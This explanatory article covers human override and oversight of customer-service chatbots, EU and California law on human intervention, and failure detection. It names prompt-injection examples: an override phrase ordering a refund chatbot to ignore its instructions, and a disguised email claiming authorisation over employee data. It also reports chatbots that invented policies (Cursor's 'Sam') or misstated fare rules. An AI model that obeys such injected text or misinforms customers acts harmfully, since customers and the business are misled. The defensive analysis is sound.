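# Human intervention and override for AI chatbots

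## What it means to override a chatbot

An AI chatbot is software that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Many can also take actions such as looking up orders, changing bookings and paying out refunds. A chatbot's provider is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer is the organisation, such as a shop, that uses it in its own work. A person overrides a chatbot by deciding to disregard, replace or reverse what it said or did. For example, a shop worker might grant a refund that the chatbot refused, or a manager might cancel a payment it should not have made.

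Override is one part of human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The usual slogan for this, "a human in the loop", is vaguer than it sounds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields in which the human had different jobs: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback for training in machine learning. A shop that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these, so it helps to look at where in the system a person could be placed.

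### One message through a refund chatbot

Take an online retailer whose chatbot can pay refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

An input filter first checks her text. This is a guardrail, an automatic rule or filter that limits what a chatbot may receive, say or do. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes several such filters working together, with a refund system as its example. One model flags off-topic messages, another flags attempts to trick the chatbot, and plain rules cap message length or block listed terms. In the guide's diagram, a message that orders the chatbot to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 must pass these checks before any refund function can run.

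The software then sends the language model the customer's message together with the retailer's standing instructions (often called the system prompt). These instructions set out the refund policy and what to do in cases such as a missing order number. If the model needs facts such as the order history or the returns policy, it retrieves them from the company's records. It then generates a reply or a structured request for an action, such as refunding $40 on this order.

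*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates three steps: the model proposes an action, the surrounding software decides whether policy allows it, and the service that carries it out gives final authorisation. When a shop's chatbot requests a refund, the payment system can still refuse it, however persuasive the conversation was.

An output filter checks the reply before it reaches the customer, for instance for another customer's personal data. For refunds, this check may come too late, because the request for payment goes to the payment tool on a separate branch and the money can leave before there is a final reply to check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect.

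The retailer can also require a person to approve the action at that point. OpenAI's software then records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns a saved state. Once someone approves or rejects the refund, the same run continues from that state, so the customer doesn't have to start again even if the review takes an hour.

An intervention point is any place where a person can inspect, change or stop what happens. In the table, a human agent is a customer service worker who can take over from the chatbot, and a safety reviewer is someone who reads conversations that suggest danger to the user or others.

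| Intervention point | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | User | Rephrase, correct the chatbot, ask for a person |
| Input filter | Deployer, safety reviewer | Change the rules, release a harmless message, read a flagged conversation |
| Standing instructions | Deployer | Rewrite them or restore an earlier version |
| Language model | Provider, deployer | Retrain or withdraw the model (provider); switch to another (deployer) |
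| Company records | Deployer, human agent | Correct an entry, update a policy text, cut off access |
| Output filter | Deployer, human agent, safety reviewer | Change the rules, hold or replace a reply |
| Action | User, human agent, deployer | Confirm, refuse or reverse it; cap the amount |
| Conversation as a whole | Human agent | Take it over |
| System as a whole | Deployer, provider | Restrict it or switch it off |

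Users do more of the overriding than the word "oversight" suggests. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 74% felt comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong, and 67% preferred to approve automatic actions before the chatbot took them. Only 45% felt in control, though 78% were satisfied. These are self-reports from a young, technical group, and a retailer's customers may well check a chatbot's work less.

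A customer's power is also limited, because she can refuse an offer but cannot make the payment system pay her. Zhu and Cai distinguish the party that delegates authority to a system, the operator who approves or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people whom the system affects, who may be neither. Here the retailer delegates authority, its staff are the operators, and the customer with the broken kettle is the person affected. If the chatbot wrongly turns her down, she needs a member of staff to override it, which is why the transfer to a human agent matters so much.

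Staff may also lack the real power to override a chatbot. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the information needed to judge the decision, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. It gives the example of Poland's employment offices, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. A refund worker whose manager counts every override against her has similarly limited authority in practice.

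### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The retailer has to decide how closely people should control refunds. A worker could approve every refund before the money moves, or the chatbot could issue refunds by itself while a worker supervises and steps in. In either case, a manager decides whether a chatbot should handle refunds at all. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent expert group wrote, call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command, names that are now common.

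*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the same group, defines the terms more fully. "In the loop" means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. "On the loop" means people can intervene while designing the system and can monitor its operation. "In command" means people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

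Later writers have distinguished more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, distinguishes them by timing: a person in the loop acts before the action, while a person on the loop acts afterwards and must be able to reverse it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux, who distinguish them by causal role: the process yields no output without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop stands outside the process and can prevent, modify or override its output. By that definition, the worker in the refund chatbot example is in the loop if the refunds stop when she goes home.

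Baum and Laux argue that only the person on the loop oversees the system in the full sense, because an approver is part of the process. The expert group, however, counts both roles as oversight, and it mentions the power to override a decision under "in command". For a chatbot, it seems most useful to distinguish the roles by what the person does: approving in advance, supervising and stepping in (before or after the money moves), or deciding whether the system runs.

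Each form of oversight has a different weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control in the loop as the strongest and slowest form, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Supervision on the loop is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. In the book's third form, "over the loop", people set objectives and review aggregate results. This works at any volume but reveals harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes. Our retailer might let the chatbot refund the kettle under supervision, require a worker's approval to refund a $900 television, and have a manager review the monthly totals and decide whether to continue the arrangement.

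The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) worked in fields such as energy and defence, where errors can have serious consequences. They agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move people onto the loop as confidence grew. AESIA leaves the choice of the level of oversight to the deployer and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for it. It wants a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever the level.

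One worker can hold two of these jobs at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a repeating cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a faulty diagnosis and also reports the pattern to the people responsible for the whole system. A refund worker who corrects the same mistake five times in a morning should also be able to report it, because the repetition suggests a fault in the chatbot more than anything particular to one customer.

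### Anomalies and gaming

An anomaly is unintended behaviour of the chatbot. For example, the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the chatbot starts telling customers that they have 90, without anyone having tricked it. Gaming is a user's deliberate attempt to make the chatbot, or the staff behind it, give something the rules do not allow. For example, a customer who has already received his refund writes that it never arrived and asks for it again. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 draws a similar distinction on a larger scale between malfunctions and malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm.

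The 90-day error needs correction. The retailer finds the cause, perhaps an old policy text in its records, and fixes it. It then checks that the chatbot gives the right answer and decides what to do for customers who relied on the wrong one. A later update may accidentally bring the error back.

The man with the missing refund keeps trying to get it, and each refusal gives him some information about what to try next. If the retailer instructs the chatbot to check the payment record first, he can write that his bank returned the money. If that fails, he can make a threat or contact a human agent who has not seen the earlier conversation.

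OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes similar adaptation in a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email, to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Early attacks could be blunt commands on a Wikipedia page. As models got better at resisting those, attackers began using con artists' methods. One email from 2025 was written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and contained a statement that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee data. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI adds that filters which sort inputs into malicious and ordinary do not usually catch such elaborate attacks, because detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the context. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely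 to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Unlike these attackers, the refund cheat is the user himself and needs no hidden text. But OpenAI explicitly compares the problem to customer service, where a support worker who can grant refunds will sometimes meet people who lie or threaten, so the employer uses fixed systems to limit how much any one customer can get. Likewise, a payment system that blocks a second refund on the same order stops the chatbot's user from cheating even if nobody detects the lie.

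A retailer that treats gaming as a series of anomalies will patch one story after another. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will accuse honest customers of fraud for believing its own chatbot. The two problems can also merge, as when someone discovers the 90-day error and tells a forum about it. When a refund looks wrong, a worker often cannot tell which problem she has. Pausing the payment is a sensible first step in either case, and the retailer can diagnose the problem afterward.

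### Why a guardrail is not human intervention

People write a guardrail's rules before a case arises, and nobody looks at the case itself, so the guardrail's action is not human intervention. For example, a crude filter against "ignore previous instructions" could block a customer who types, "Please ignore my previous message, the order number is 4417." This is a false positive, a harmless message that a detector wrongly flags. A worker who reads it will quickly see the mistake and override the guardrail by letting the message through.

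EU law also distinguishes built-in constraints from human oversight. *Recital 73*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists constraints that a system cannot itself override, and separately the people assigned to oversee it, who need competence, training and authority.

Software documentation can use the term "human review" for a step that involves no human. OpenAI describes guardrails as automatic checks and human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" approves or rejects an action. If a policy decides, the review is automatic too. The sample program on the same page, which cancels an order, prints "Approval required" and then approves the cancellation on the next line. The automatic approval is presumably a placeholder for a real decision, but a developer who copied the code unchanged would have an approval step that no person takes part in.

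Guardrails and people work best in sequence. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes such a sequence for software that writes medication instructions for patients. Automatic checks score each text for readability and for consistency with its source. A text that fails a threshold goes to a human reviewer, who must deal with it before release. Supervisors track the rate of alerts, and the reviewers' findings lead to changes in the rules, prompts and thresholds. The paper reports no user study, so it offers no evidence yet that reviewers catch the errors that matter. In the refund chatbot, a filter could similarly hold a doubtful claim for a worker to grant or refuse. If she keeps granting the same kind of claim, the manager should change the filter.

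## What the law requires and why

A retailer in the European Union can mostly decide whether a person ever reviews its chatbot's refunds. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A refund chatbot normally isn't classified as high-risk, but a chatbot that scores job applicants is. Separate laws on data protection and consumer rights sometimes entitle people to have a person make a decision or talk with them, and in September 2026 California passed a law on reaching a human agent that applies to ordinary customer service.

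### Oversight of high-risk systems

Suppose the retailer uses a chatbot to interview applicants for warehouse jobs. The chatbot scores their answers and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. The provider can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (here, the retailer) to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a button that pauses all interviews, and tell the retailer to have a recruiter reread some of the rejected applicants' interviews. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

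Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include risk management, suitable training data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight comes after them, so the errors that reach the recruiter are those that testing and data checks missed. Article 14 rests on the assumption that people can catch at least some of these errors, but experiments only partly support this assumption.

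Article 14 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the system's intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a manager might use the interview scores to decide which new workers get the better shifts, or an applicant might paste in a line ordering the chatbot to award full marks. The article doesn't mention this kind of trick, but it's easy to foresee that applicants will try it, so a provider that plans oversight only for accidents has probably done too little.

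Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the people overseeing the system must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor it, so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". If an update makes the interview chatbot mark down everyone who writes in short sentences, the recruiter needs a way to notice, such as a weekly chart of scores. The second is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. The third is to interpret the output correctly. For a score of 62, that means knowing what the number measures and whether 62 is meaningfully worse than 65. The fourth is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The fifth is to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to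 a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest of these. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of the problem, and a recruiter can know that people trust scores too much and still do it herself. The stop button raises a more practical difficulty, because a safe state is easy to picture for a factory machine but the Act doesn't define one for a conversation. For the interview chatbot, it presumably means that stopping the software doesn't lose the answers applicants have already given or leave them waiting for another question. Stopping the chatbot doesn't undo earlier rankings, so the recruiter also needs the power to reverse those.

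The legislators gave their reasons in the Act's recitals. In Recital 27, they describe AI as a tool that should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and remain under human control. Under Recital 73, people should be able to make sure that a system works as intended and deal with its effects throughout its life, and they need information from the system to decide if, when and how to step in. In recitals on particular uses, the legislators warn that hiring software can affect careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities, and that credit scoring can decide whether someone gets money, housing or electricity.

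The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives another reason: nobody can reliably find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated a job applicant unfairly. This is a good argument for involving a person, but it also makes the job harder for the recruiter who must interpret the score, because she can't find out where it came from either. She can still reread the interview and form her own view, if she has the time.

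### What the deployer must do

Article 14 is mainly about design. Article 26 covers the deployer, which in this example is the retailer. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Some managers in the Polish employment offices forbade overrides. An employer that did the same with a high-risk system would have trouble showing that it had given its staff the necessary authority.

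The Act sets no minimum number of overseers or time per case, and the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A retailer that assigns one recruiter to oversee 3,000 interviews a week breaks no numerical rule. A regulator could still argue that she lacks the necessary support, and that argument would be stronger if the provider's instructions assumed a lighter load. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so one overseer is enough for a chatbot.

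The retailer must also monitor the system. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must manage the data they feed in, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. They must inform workers and their representatives if they use the system in the workplace, and tell individuals when it contributes to decisions about them. An applicant would therefore learn that software had helped to assess her. If she complains after seven months, the retailer may already have deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep it longer.

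Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small firms.

### Which chatbots count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the stand-alone high-risk uses under eight headings, including employment, education and access to essential services. The list is exhaustive, and a shop's customer service isn't on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list and give examples. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes them as a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. Even the final version won't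 be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow it.

A system's class is determined by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Chatbots that run on the same language model for the same retailer could therefore carry quite different legal duties. The table applies the draft's reasoning to tasks a retailer might give a chatbot.

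| Chatbot's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling returns | No | Outside the listed uses |
| Arranging interview times | No | Purely logistical |
| Scoring applicants' answers | Yes | Influences who gets an interview |
| Explaining a credit application form | No | Doesn't assess the customer |
| Handling complaints about a refused loan | No, unless it reassesses the customer | Comes after the credit decision |
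| Estimating whether a customer will repay | Yes | Assesses creditworthiness |

A retailer can't take its interview chatbot out of the high-risk class by promising that a recruiter will make the final decision. The European Commission writes in the draft that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and so doesn't change its class. In one of its examples, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another example is a background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process. The provider and deployer must ensure human oversight once a system is high-risk, so they can't also use that oversight to argue that the system isn't high-risk.

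The Act exempts some systems within the listed areas if they pose no significant risk. The provider must show that the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of these exemptions. In one of the European Commission's employment examples, a tool that proposes interview slots and records requests for a sign language interpreter is exempt. If the tool also ranked applicants by how quickly they replied, it would be helping to select them and would no longer be exempt.

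A retailer might instead buy a general-purpose chatbot and use it for hiring. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. If the provider did exclude hiring and the retailer used the chatbot for it anyway, the retailer would have changed the intended purpose and could take on the provider's obligations, including designing the chatbot for human oversight under Article 14. A shop manager could do this unknowingly by adding "also screen the warehouse applicants" to the chatbot's instructions.

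Splitting the work between several chatbots doesn't avoid the legal requirements either. If one collects the applicant's answers, another summarises them and a third produces the ranking, the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

The treatment of credit seems harder to defend. The draft excludes chatbots that handle complaints about refused loans from the high-risk class, as long as they don't reassess the applicant. But a customer who thinks the lender's software has misjudged her has a particularly good reason to want a person, and if a chatbot wrongly dismisses her complaint, the refusal stands. The draft also excludes chatbots that tell applicants how particular answers may change their chance of approval. This could help honest people complete a confusing form, but it could equally help dishonest applicants choose false answers that improve their chances.

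### What an ordinary chatbot owes, and when

The AI Act's main requirement for the returns chatbot is disclosure. Under Article 50, the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must know this by the time of the first interaction. The Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2026. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026), the guidelines aim to reduce deception and manipulation by making chatbots and synthetic content immediately recognisable.

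Disclosure helps a customer decide how far to trust an answer and might prompt her to ask for a person, but it doesn't entitle her to one. A chatbot can disclose that it is software, refuse her a refund and end the conversation without breaching Article 50.

The retailer must also support what the Act calls AI literacy among the staff who operate its AI systems, whatever the systems' risk class. The EU weakened this duty in 2026. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and now have to take measures that support it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A short training session on how the chatbot fails would be a sensible start for a support team.

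The same amendments, made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone the chatbot disclosure duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a separate grace period, until 2 December 2026, for marking AI-generated content.

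One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official EU standard are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have little guidance on what counts as an adequate stop button beyond the text of Article 14.

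### Decisions with no person involved

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so until December 2027 it will often be the stronger protection for someone rejected by a hiring chatbot. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

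A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A rejected job applicant can therefore invoke Article 22 herself, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act gives the means of override to the recruiter, who may never think to use them.

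Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if the recruiter really weighs each application. European data protection authorities have long held that a token human step isn't enough to avoid the article, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score to grant or refuse a contract. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally approve the outcome.

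Losing $40 on the kettle is probably not a significant effect under the law, though a lawyer could argue that refusing the refund has a legal effect because it denies the customer a right under the sales contract. Her case would be stronger if the chatbot wrongly marked her as a fraudster and closed her account.

The rule may change. The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package proposes amending the GDPR to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case noted that those amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes entered into force.

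### Reaching a person in the EU

Most people who want to override a returns chatbot would be content to speak to someone who can fix the problem. EU consumer law requires businesses to be reachable, and the Court of Justice considered whether online chat can satisfy that duty in a case brought against Amazon by a German federation of consumer organisations. According to EUbusiness, the federation complained that Amazon gave no fax number and showed its telephone number only after several steps. It argued that the automated callback service and online chat weren't sufficient substitutes.

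In July 2019, the court ruled largely in Amazon's favour, holding that national law can't require online traders to provide a telephone number in all circumstances. Pinsent Masons' *EU court rules on Amazon contact info obligations* quotes the central passage, which accepts other means of contact, such as instant messaging or callback, provided consumers can reach the trader quickly and communicate efficiently. A number that appears only after a series of clicks didn't automatically break the rules either. RPC's *CJEU confirms that e-commerce platforms need not make a telephone number available* adds that a trader that already had a telephone line or email address for consumers had to disclose it unless it offered another direct and efficient channel.

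The judgment does not mean that a retailer can now replace its whole support team with a chatbot, for two reasons. First, the EU has since changed the directive that the court was interpreting. Since May 2022, online traders have had to give consumers both a telephone number and an email address, so chat can only be an extra channel. Second, the court considered chat as a way of communicating with the trader, in a case that did not depend on whether a human was answering. A chatbot that repeats the same three suggestions to someone with a cracked kettle does not provide efficient communication. But the judgment leaves open whether a customer may still insist on a person when the chatbot usually solves the problem in a minute. A planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may address this.

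EU law gives consumers an explicit right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, for example on a website. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, requires traders to explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her. If the trader uses online tools for this, a term broad enough to include chatbots, she can request and obtain human intervention before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards. More specific EU rules take priority over the directive for some products.

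For loans, the EU's new consumer credit directive goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because its protections don't depend on the decision being wholly automated. Since 20 November 2026, consumers have been able to request an explanation, give their own view and ask for a review of the decision whenever a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data. A customer who applies for credit to buy a $900 television therefore has a much clearer claim to deal with a person than one whose television arrives broken.

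### California's right to a human agent

California's new Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) also covers the case of the broken television. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. No federal proposal had become law by the signing, including a 2025 Senate bill that would have let callers demand a transfer to a call centre in the United States.

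The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. It defines a customer as a natural person living in California, as determined by the address on their account. In April, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill seemed to cover a Californian temporarily studying in New York. The final wording probably still covers that student if she keeps her home address on the account.

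During its regular business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where it provides customer service, including its chatbot. It can do this by recognising commonly understood commands, so typing "speak to a person" should work. The company must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes of her request or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can return a call within one business hour instead. Once she reaches an agent, the company must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or for more than an hour in total.

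A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. For example, a retailer that staffs for normal demand but misses the 15-minute target during the Christmas rush probably hasn't broken the law. The good-faith standard applies only to the time limits, not to the duty to provide a way to ask for a person or the ban on presenting a chatbot as human. The company must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

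Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck in a loop can't sue under it. The penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A single penalty is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The total could become serious if every customer who fails to reach a person counts as a separate violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation.

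The exemptions are fairly broad. The law excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control. It doesn't apply to most hospital communications, credit reporting agencies, business-to-business lines, or telecommunications and water services that comply with existing state rules. Its definition of services excludes those with a free option. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a company doesn't have to open a channel it doesn't already offer on 1 January 2027.

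The bill was much stricter when it was introduced on 20 January 2026. It then described human support from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day and a five-minute limit, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that legislators extended the limit to 15 minutes and reduced the duty to connect customers to a good faith effort, with an appointment as an alternative. They also dropped the attorney general's power to write detailed regulations and a requirement for companies to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach an agent. They tightened only the threshold for penalties, from a "pattern or practice" of violations in an early version to a single violation in the final law.

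Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, the bill's author, presented it as help for people "trapped in endless phone holds or frustrating AI chatbot loops" in his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). A trade union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, a coalition of unions argues that chatbots misunderstand complex needs, get stuck in loops and give scripted answers. They add that the delay can harm someone who needs a pharmacist, or who loses hours of work trying to arrange a simple appointment. An Assembly analysis from the California Legislature also records the unions' concern that chatbots will displace workers. That interest doesn't make their account of the loops wrong. The California Assembly Committee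 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes the same problem as "chatbot purgatory", while acknowledging that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply at any hour.

The evidence that customers want this is suggestive but thin. The Senate analysis quotes an executive's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or fewer than a quarter of everyone surveyed, would wait longer than five minutes. The original five-minute limit was closer to what these people said they would tolerate than the 15-minute limit that passed.

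Businesses objected mainly to cost and rigidity. In June, CalChamber argued that the requirements would raise operating and compliance costs, and might worsen service and increase prices. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that reaching a human can be difficult, but called the five-minute version too rigid. Internet Works, an industry group that the Senate committee quotes, argued that agents under time pressure will hurry customers off the line without solving their problems. It also warned that telephone support can be less secure than online tools for verifying customers' identities, and that companies might replace chatbots with static help pages.

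The amendments address some of this. The appointment option relieves pressure at busy times, and companies without telephone support don't have to add it if customers can promptly reach an agent another way. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) still objected in late August to the bill's effect on business-to-business services, and the final text exempts lines used solely for business-to-business communications. The worry about retreat is more persuasive, because email falls outside the 15-minute rule and a company could meet some of its obligations more cheaply by steering customers towards a slower channel.

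The law also sets few requirements for what happens once the customer reaches an agent. An agent can be any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service, and the law does not require that this person be able to change the chatbot's decision. Under AB 1609, a retailer could connect the customer with the broken television to a contractor within four minutes, and the contractor could simply repeat the chatbot's refusal. By contrast, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence, training and authority.

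## Detecting that a chatbot is going wrong

A worker can correct a chatbot's mistake only if someone notices it. Customers often don't realize an answer is wrong, so they don't complain, and a fluent reply gives the company little reason to check it. Companies can watch for warning signs within each conversation and for changes across thousands of them. Both approaches miss some faults and raise false alarms.

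### Two wrong answers that raised no alarm

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023, three days after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

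Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have run on a language model, but the mistake would have been just as hard to notice if it had. The question was routine, and the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to object to the answer. Moffatt phoned an employee that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the deadline.

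In April 2025 the coding assistant Cursor began logging customers out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, which described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The policy didn't exist, but the email called "one device per subscription" a core security feature, according to eWeek. Customers exposed the error by comparing their experiences on Hacker News and Reddit, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before a cofounder publicly corrected it.

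A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections seems to have been the real cause of the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which relays a report by The Register. Sam's answer did extra damage because a customer who believes the logouts are policy has no reason to report a bug. Cursor refunded the customer who raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

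Most chatbot failures may be silent like these. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no open sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Many of these conversations consisted of a single question and answer, so the user had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no open sign from the user fell to 50%.

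The researchers also gave 2,000 of the old questions to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Failures fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most were still invisible. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because each test ended with the model's reply, so no user could have objected. The drop in failures is more informative, but rarer failures are also harder to detect without many false alarms.

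### Signals within one conversation

**A request for a person** is the easiest signal to detect. The software looks for phrases such as "speak to a human", or a language model classifies each message by what the customer wants. Phrase lists miss indirect requests such as "Is there anyone who can actually look at this?" Some customers ask for a person before the chatbot has done anything, so a request is a good reason to connect them but weak evidence of a fault. The absence of a request is even weaker evidence that the chatbot is working, because most people who get a plausible wrong answer, as Moffatt did, wouldn't think to ask for a person.

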